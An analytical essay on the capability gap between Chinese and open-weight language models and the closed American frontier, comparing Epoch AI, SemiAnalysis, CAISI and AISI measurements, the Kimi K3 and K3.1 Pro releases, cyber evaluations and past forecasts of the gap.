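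The near ties on Arena look premature, because open models twice drew level with the frontier there three or four months before they did on SemiAnalysis' tests. In August 2024, open models were almost level on Arena, but Llama 3.1 405B had 86 on SemiAnalysis' combined score for the tests of that period, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 closed that gap in December, with 94.1. When R1 and o1 were almost tied on Arena, R1 was 12.1 points behind on a newer set of tests. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025.

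## How long Chinese and open-weight models have taken to catch up

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the most capable models by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months. In between, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. All three estimates use the ECI, but they count differently:

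| Comparison | Average lag | Averaged over | When a follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, reported as 3 | Levels of capability | The difference is not statistically significant |
| Chinese and American, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | Days | The scores are within 1 point |
| Open and closed, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Days | The follower wins in at least 5% of samples |

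Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, and Epoch notes that the Chinese and open-model gaps closely resemble each other, so the seven-month figure doesn't mean that Chinese models were twice as far behind as open ones. Part of the difference comes from averaging one gap over days and the other over levels of capability. Only the average over days includes the time between releases, when a follower's lag grows.

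Llama explains part of the remaining difference between the average lags of open and Chinese models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 in Epoch's October data, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 33 days earlier, scored 130. Epoch treated that as a tie, so it counted no gap between open and closed models from then until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. This lowers the average lag for open models but not for Chinese ones, because Llama is American. A two-point difference would also be too large to count as a tie under the rule Epoch used to compare countries.

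Chinese models took between four and 14 months to catch up. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which was released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model matched until May 2024.

The rise from three months to four isn't good evidence that open models fell further behind. The October estimate had a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and switching from levels to days would by itself tend to raise the figure.

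### Three eras of catching up

In August 2026 SemiAnalysis argued that the gap moves in cycles. A leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then other developers work out what it did and close the gap. SemiAnalysis divided the period since 2022 into three eras and gave each its own tests, because a benchmark stops separating the best models once developers have trained for it. It then measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era:

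| Era | Tests | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | Including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

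The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The tests then consisted of school word problems, short programs, trivia and multiple-choice questions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of obscure, doctoral-level questions, and the tests for agents cover software engineering, web research and office work.

SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself, using the kind of hardware and software available when each open model came out. For each era, it set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and weighted every test equally. Llama 2 70B, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9 in 2023, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. The reasoning era began with a much smaller gap of 12.1 points because DeepSeek released R1 so quickly.

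From these results SemiAnalysis concludes that the time open models need to catch up halves with each era, and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

### Does the time really halve?

Three points give only two ratios, and both depend on which models SemiAnalysis chose.

In the agent era, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 17 days after Claude Opus 4.5, and it scored higher on SemiAnalysis' own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 did with a score of 72.4. SemiAnalysis started the era with Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the first reliable agent. That reason is sensible but unrelated to the scores being compared. Starting with GPT-5.2 would reduce the fall in catch-up time from the previous era to about 30%.

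The 8.5-month lag for the reasoning era runs from OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024 to the release of R1-0528. If the score R1-0528 matched was that of the finished o1, which OpenAI released that December, the lag was only 5.3 months. The original R1 had already matched o1-preview on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview came out.

The first era probably ended before Llama 3.1 405B, too. Llama scored 86, about ten points more than it needed to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a weaker model could have matched it earlier. In Epoch's October data, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, scored 125.5 and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 119.6. Epoch also counts DeepSeek-V2 as level in May 2024 with GPT-4, which is much stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models might do worse on different tests, but their results suggest that open models took about 14 months to match GPT-3.5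 Turbo.

With these choices, the catch-up times for the three eras are 14, 5.3 and 6 months instead of 17, 8.5 and 4.8. Catching up still became much faster after the first era, but it didn't become faster again in the third.

The ECI gives more points to work with. In Epoch's data from May 2026, five open models released since July 2025 each set a new open record. The table counts the time from the first closed model to score at least as high, without treating near misses as ties:

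| Open model | Release date | First closed model at its level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |

The five lags do not fall steadily. The ECI and SemiAnalysis give almost the same lag for Kimi K2.6, so the two methods differ mainly in the trend they show. Individual lags are also quite sensitive to small differences in score. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, and a slightly higher score would have given GLM-5.1 a lag of under five months.

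Other estimates disagree about the trend partly because they start at different points. yaroslavvb found the widest gap, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and gaps of about two to three and a half months more recently. *How far behind are open models* found the smallest gap around DeepSeek-R1, which was released in January 2025, less than four weeks after V3. An estimate that starts with V3 will therefore tend to show the gap shrinking, and one that starts with R1 will tend to show it growing. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute also found that the lag in hacking skills had shrunk.

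Chinese and open-weight models took a long time to catch up in 2023 and early 2024. Since then, their lag on general indexes has mostly been between two and eight months, and the evidence that it is still shrinking is weak.

When the frontier speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability. When the frontier was gaining 6 ECI points a year, a model four months behind was 2 points behind. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the same lag would be almost 5 points.

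### Kimi K3 and the claim that the American lead was gone

Moonshot, which had roughly 300 employees, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages and third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 was still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol had been out for a week.

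Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* began, "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." Its evidence was that K3 ranked first for web pages, placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, and cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. Shares in Google, SpaceX and Nvidia fell between 2% and 4.4% that day.

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, made the same case in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

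He was right by the Intelligence Index. K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, so the lag was five to seven weeks. But scaling01's preliminary ECI score for K3 gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

The choice of tests explains much of this difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. Moonshot's own list is similarly weighted, with agent and vision tests making up 24 of its 35 tests. It has no tests of long documents or cybersecurity, and hardly any of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

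Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six. He thought its benchmark scores modestly overstated how useful it was, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol did on similar tests. He pointed out that K3 was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap had to be more than three months. Early users quoted in his review mostly agreed, though a few thought K3 belonged beside Fable 5 and Sol. Several found it excellent at front-end and 3D work, but one reported that it completed only 70 to 90% of what he asked for.

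People at competing American companies were also divided. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, judged K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of early 2026, which implies a lag of roughly 4–6 months. A colleague who posts as roon considered it at least equal to the public frontier, though he expected people to find it somewhat less useful than its scores suggested. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its scores exceptionally strong but suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Nathan Lambert argued in his essay *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

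Release dates also made the gap look smaller. SemiAnalysis considers the possibility that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If Anthropic had immediately released a model as good as Fable 5, K3's lag on the Intelligence Index would have been about five months instead of five weeks. The time Moonshot needed to prepare K3 for release would offset some of that difference.

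Four to six months is a better estimate of K3's general lag than "a matter of weeks", which describes only the choice facing a customer who wanted a model for ordinary coding in July 2026. That choice soon changed, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 less than seven weeks after Moonshot announced K3.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American open models

In October Kimi K3.1 Pro came even closer to first place. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. No open model had ranked so high against the frontier before. (K3 scored 57 in July on an earlier version of the index, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.) By Raschka's count on the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. Anthropic released the stronger Fable 5.2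 five days later.

American open models had been well behind the Chinese ones for more than a year. In Epoch's data from late 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scores almost 7 points below DeepSeek-R1, which was over two months older. In the May 2026 data, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores 5 points below a Qwen model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier. Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot announced K3. According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), Thinking Machines had used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's early post-training data. In his essay, Lambert called Inkling strong but not at K3's level.

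Amazon narrowed the gap with Ergo, which it released on 1 December 2026. Raschka's comparison puts Ergo 175 days behind the closed frontier, so the frontier reached Ergo's level on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. The frontier reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September. By this measure Ergo, the best American open model, is 84 days behind K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one.

Those three months are a difference in capability, expressed as the time the frontier took to advance by that much. Americans didn't necessarily take that long to match a Chinese open model. Raschka's figures also imply that Ergo scores higher than the original Kimi K3, and Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights only 27 days before Ergo came out.

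Amazon (2026) compared the two open models with closed ones:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA, agent tasks | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, scientific computing | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FMR-Bench, Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

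Both open models beat both closed ones on the first two tests and trail far behind on the other two. Ergo beats K3.1 Pro only on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon kept the data for those tasks out of training, but it drew the tasks from its own businesses and may have trained Ergo for similar work. Ergo is still a big improvement on earlier American open models such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which scored 28.1 on the same private test.

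### What spreads quickly

Published designs spread between competitors within months or a couple of years. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, which let a model keep a compact running summary of a text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. Moonshot developed a related method, Kimi Delta Attention, and used it in K3. Alibaba's recent Qwen models and the American Olmo Hybrid have similar designs, according to Lambert's essay.

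Chinese companies also use each other's methods. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention but replaces the other 24 attention layers with a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which uses only selected earlier tokens. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines methods from Moonshot and DeepSeek.

Reasoning training spread quickly even though OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret. DeepSeek took about four months to release a comparable model, and did so before many American companies. Mowshowitz thinks the timing helped, because reinforcement learning still needed so little compute that a company with few chips could compete. DeepSeek then published its method, so others didn't have to work it out for themselves.

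Catching up is also cheaper than leading, because a follower already knows that an approach works and can skip many failed experiments. This could explain how Moonshot came so close with much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese laboratories also had fewer customers to serve for most of this period, which left more of their chips free for training.

Scores and release dates aren't enough to separate the effects of these causes from one another, or from those of distillation and tuning to benchmarks. When Moonshot built K3, it changed the size of its base model, the design, the data and the reinforcement learning all at once. Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that 65% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from tuning to tests, shallow generalisation and cheating, 15% from distilling Claude, and only 10% from innovations that the leading American laboratories didn't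 already have. Lambert thinks distillation contributed a small part at most, and credits most of the gains to Moonshot's own work on data, algorithms and training environments.

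## Where the followers remain further behind

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation depended heavily on the ability being tested. On OTIS-AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The gap was much wider on rewriting programs in a different programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%, and on abstract puzzles, where they scored 46% and 79%.

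### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's scores on individual tests explain most of the disagreement:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025, mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
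| PUMaC 2024, mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience, science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

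On the first six tests, V4 Pro scores slightly higher on average than Opus 4.6, which is consistent with DeepSeek's account. On the last three, none of which are in DeepSeek's technical report, it averages almost 16 points lower. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private, but it did choose which of the other tests to publish. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests in advance and did not select them by their results.

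CAISI's equal weighting of five fields also affects V4 Pro's overall score, because only one test covers hacking and only one covers abstract reasoning. If the weights apply to the nine tests in the table, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each count for a fifth of the score and PortBench for a tenth. V4 Pro did worst on these three tests, which would together make up half of its score, while the three mathematics tests would together make up a fifth.

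CAISI's figure is the better guide to general ability because it covers work that DeepSeek left out. But the eight-month gap depends on the mix of fields CAISI tested. On science problems alone, V4 Pro was much closer to the frontier.

### The same weak fields in other models

CAISI had already found this pattern in earlier Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

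Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern when CAISI tested it that November. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and it beat GPT-5 on SMT 2025 by 93.1% to 91.8%. It trailed GPT-5 by about seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, and scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, another set of hacking challenges.

In July 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but it scored only 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 in the May evaluation.

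GLM-5.2's lag was about six months, compared with eight for V4 Pro, but a change in CAISI's tests could account for much of the difference. The 15 benchmarks behind the July estimate don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst. The individual scores also give little evidence that GLM-5.2 improved on V4 Pro. The two models were within about two points of each other on all seven tests of mathematics, science and software, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did do better at hacking challenges, with 39% against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro.

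### Objections to CAISI's evaluations

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, point out that V4 Pro's low overall score depends on three tests, each with a weakness. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench.

These criticisms of each test are fair, but the three results agree closely, with V4 Pro trailing Opus 4.6 by 14, 17 and 16 points. An outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote ARC-AGI-2, and CAISI scored every model on it in the same way. CAISI's July report describes CTF-Archive as public, so PortBench is the only one of the three that CAISI alone can run. An error specific to PortBench would not explain the other two results.

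Brand and Lambert also object to the harness, the software through which the models worked. CAISI gave its agents a command line, a simple loop and a fixed budget of tokens, whereas developers train their models for richer software such as Claude Code. A simple harness can make models look much less capable than they are. They mention benchmarks on which models appear unable to move an application to another programming language, although a million-line change has done this for Bun, a tool for running JavaScript.

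A poor harness makes every model look weaker, so it doesn't necessarily mean the gap is smaller than CAISI measured. Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier in practice, but Lambert thinks closed models lead by more. CAISI replies that its scores are comparable because it used the same harness and budget for all models.

The budget could still favour one side. CAISI counts the tokens a model uses as

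weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

and allows one million of them for each PortBench task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes 150 steps. The agent reads 200,000 tokens of new material along the way and rereads 100,000 tokens at every step. The input then costs 46,000 + 300,000 = 346,000 weighted tokens. A model that writes 2,000 tokens at each step finishes with a total of 646,000. A model that writes 5,000 would need 1,096,000, so it runs out after about 137 steps. Chinese models that reason at great length could lose points this way. But long answers also cost money and time, so a fixed budget measures something that customers care about.

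CAISI makes some allowances for the models it tests. It runs open models on its own servers with the settings their developers recommend, and it checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it also used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt; scores were 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than most of the mathematics gaps in the table above, so a poorly chosen prompt could have turned a near tie into a clear American lead.

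CAISI is also part of a government that wants American companies to win. When it published the September 2025 evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The press releases therefore deserve scepticism, but the evaluations include some results that favour Chinese models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when the model worked as an agent.

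V4 Pro's lag on Epoch AI's index, calculated the simplest way, also offers some reassurance, because it almost matches CAISI's figure.

### Hacking ability

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a joint test of the model's cyberattack ability. They used ExploitBench, a public 41-task benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, while leading American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the benchmark's highest level on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

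The agencies also ran the models on a cyber range, a simulated company network in which a model has to complete a sequence of 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole sequence in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that rating is less certain than those of the other models. The agencies also switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which the public can't do, so the test compares what the models are able to do. The gap in what ordinary users can get from them is smaller, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

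A 44-point gap need not mean a long lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the same month, estimates that the best open models trailed by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

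The closed frontier had jumped in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had ever measured. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's tests and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. But both CAISI and AISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6 from February. Because the frontier had moved so quickly, a large gap in scores could mean a lag of only a few months.

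AISI's estimate of the gap, four to seven months, was down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks it slightly underestimates open models because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. When it tested the models on a larger set of short tasks, with 50 million tokens per task, the open models matched the same closed models as before, so token limits are less likely to explain the gap on those tasks.

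Kimi K3.1 Pro went further than any earlier open model. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and AISI treats it as representative of that month's closed frontier. The lag was therefore between four and five months, whether counted to K3.1 Pro's release or to the publication of its weights. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held".

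There is still little evidence for a tie. On one range, K3.1 Pro finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so one model could be considerably better than the other. Neither finished the hardest range. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same agent setup, with Mythos 5's safeguards disabled.

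AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot also reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities before release. AISI's result may therefore understate how close Moonshot could have come.

### Public and private benchmarks

The analysis that timed how long open models took to cross closed models' score thresholds on 17 benchmarks also compared public tests with private ones. It found open models roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, which include ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath and WeirdML. The analysis used about 110 measurements in total.

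The private and public benchmarks contain different kinds of test, so secrecy might not explain the difference between their gaps. For example, all three benchmarks that the authors class as reasoning are private, and reasoning had the largest gap of any category. They suspect that secrecy matters more than subject, but they have too few measurements to separate the two effects.

The method can also make a follower look further behind than its newest model is. Suppose closed models reach 20%, 30% and 40% on a test in January, May and September, and the first open model tested scores 40% the following January. The lags are twelve, eight and four months, which average eight, but the open model is only four months behind the first closed model to score 40%. After publication, one author said this was why Kimi K2.5 was assigned a ten-month lag, though the model was closer to the frontier than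 that.

The problem could be worse on private tests, because an open developer can't run them and has to wait for the owner to test its model. The analysis left out cases where an untested model would probably have changed the result. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, which were overruled only to include more measurements.

Their original post gives other reasons why the private figure may be too high. OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, and closed developers could have seen ARC's questions when their models were tested through paid services. Either would lengthen the lag by helping closed models reach a threshold early. Outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly, which also lengthens the lag. V4 Pro had no official ARC-AGI-2 score, and the authors were reluctant to use CAISI's 46% because CAISI tests models under different conditions. In a later reply to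 a reader, one author accepted that an official score of about 40% would add lags of about five months behind some closed models and eight or nine behind others.

Open models probably trail by more on private tests than on public ones, since CAISI found a similar contrast using different methods. The estimate of four extra months is much less certain.

### Why the gap differs between tests

Some of the American lead is hidden because scores on many tests are already near the maximum. A model can't lead by much on a test where its rival scores 97%, and this probably explains most of the near ties in mathematics. The same thing happened in 2026 between two American models, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that they looked similar in hacking partly because their scores on many of the tests were close to the maximum, and newer tests then revealed a large difference.

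But saturation can't explain the contrast within software. GPT-5.5 scored between 78% and 81% on four of CAISI's tests, so it could have led by about as much on each. V4 Pro scored 74% on two of them, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, and about 45% on the other two, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.5 also hadn't reached the limit of SWE-Bench Verified, since Mythos Preview later scored 90% on it.

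Leaked questions could produce this pattern if Chinese developers filtered their training data less carefully than American developers did, but the direct evidence for this is weak. Both sides train on text from the public web, and Chinese models did badly on hacking benchmarks whose questions were public.

A developer can also raise its model's score on a public test without having seen the questions, by building practice tasks that closely resemble them. SemiAnalysis describes this as easy. It says Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the firm's own combination of tests, but its staff still prefer Fable for daily work, partly, they say, because Anthropic's products are better.

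Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American labs do, because they want to appear close behind the leaders. He denies that this explains their success, since open models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

Lambert puts more emphasis on the supply of training environments. The leading American laboratories pay huge sums for new environments and data, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. He expects Chinese laboratories to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a popular benchmark. He expects open models to struggle in law, accounting or healthcare, where the necessary data are more often private.

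This explanation fits CAISI's results better than the others do. SWE-Bench Verified has been public for years, and developers can build similar tasks from the plentiful code on the web. PortBench also tests programming, but developers can't see its tasks and have less reason to prepare for them. On this view, a company with a limited budget buys or builds practice tasks where it can see the benefit, which would explain both why it trains for public tests and why it lacks environments for other work.

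The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 mainly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, the model would have learned less about hacking. This is possible, but it depends on the disputed claim that much of K3's ability came from distillation.

A smaller base model could also make a follower less able to handle unfamiliar tasks, but it explains the gap in hacking less well. Kimi K3 trailed far behind the frontier in July. K3.1 Pro, which Franzen notes is the same base with more post-training, reached June's frontier level of hacking in October. The two models took different tests, so their results don't measure the improvement exactly, but the base can't have been what held K3 well below that level in July. Moonshot's base may still limit its models on ARC-AGI-2 or on AISI's hardest range,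 where more post-training has not been shown to be enough.

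## Forecasts of the gap and what could change it

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the company Doubleword, calculated when open-weight models would catch up with closed ones. Dborin made the calculation about six months before the date in the title, using the best open model's lag on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in each month. The lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a line of best fit through it, when extended, reached zero on about 3 December.

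With invented figures, a 12-month gap that shrinks by 0.4 months every month reaches zero after 30 months, the time from June 2024 to December 2026. Because the method does not stop the line at zero, the projection would show open models leading by 2.4 months six months later.

No open model reached the frontier on 3 December. Ergo, which Amazon had released two days earlier, was about six months behind, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Raschka used the Progress Index, but Dborin had fitted the forecast line to the Intelligence Index, so the 93 days aren't an exact test of the forecast. K3.1 Pro came closer on the Intelligence Index, where it scored 55 in October and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. The forecast failed on both indexes, but probably by less on the Intelligence Index.

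Dborin didn't believe the forecast either, and repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks. The line fitted to their average gap was almost flat, at just under five months. Open models' gap on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the gaps on most other benchmarks had grown moderately. If all 18 benchmarks are weighted equally, an increase of about 0.8 months in each of the other 17 is enough to cancel the fall in coding. The flat line missed the measured gap of 93 days by less than two months, and the sloping one missed it by three.

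Forecasts of the gap also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. If catch-up times halve with each era, as SemiAnalysis claims, the next one after 4.8 months would be 2.4 months, and later ones would keep shrinking without reaching zero.

### What the forecasts of 2025 committed to

Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Amodei explained in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* why a Chinese company had been able to copy o1 so quickly. Laboratories had only just begun spending on reinforcement learning, so anyone with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply. He concluded that it was "temporarily the case that several companies can produce good reasoning models", and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose.

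Spending did rise, but the number of companies didn't fall. In March 2026 Stanford HAI counted six developers in the top tier of Arena's ratings, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and only 22 points separated the four American ones. Moonshot, which wasn't among the six, passed one of OpenAI's leading models on the Intelligence Index that autumn. Amodei seems to have underestimated how well followers could keep up once the training became expensive.

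RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) made nearly the opposite forecast that spring, that China would "likely match U.S. AI model capabilities this year". China didn't do so on broad measures. DeepSeek-V3.2, which set the open record on the ECI in December 2025, was 7.5 months behind. RAND's main argument, which doesn't depend on that forecast, was that comparisons between models miss America's larger advantage, its total computing capacity.

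*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes the coming years a few months at a time, gave the most precise forecast. In its mid-2026 chapter, the leading Chinese company is "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models", OpenBrain being a fictional American leader. This was a good forecast. Kimi K3 was probably four to six months behind in July 2026, and CAISI's evaluation put GLM-5.2 about six months behind.

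The scenario was less accurate about how the industry would be organised. It had the Chinese government starting to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026, but Moonshot and Alibaba were still releasing rival models that autumn. It also placed the other American companies three to nine months behind the leader. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's authors, puts the actual gap at zero to two months.

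They also found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure mixes benchmark scores with revenue, company valuations and computing, so it is only a rough guide to ability. But if the frontier moved more slowly than the scenario assumed, a six-month lag meant a smaller difference in ability than the scenario implied.

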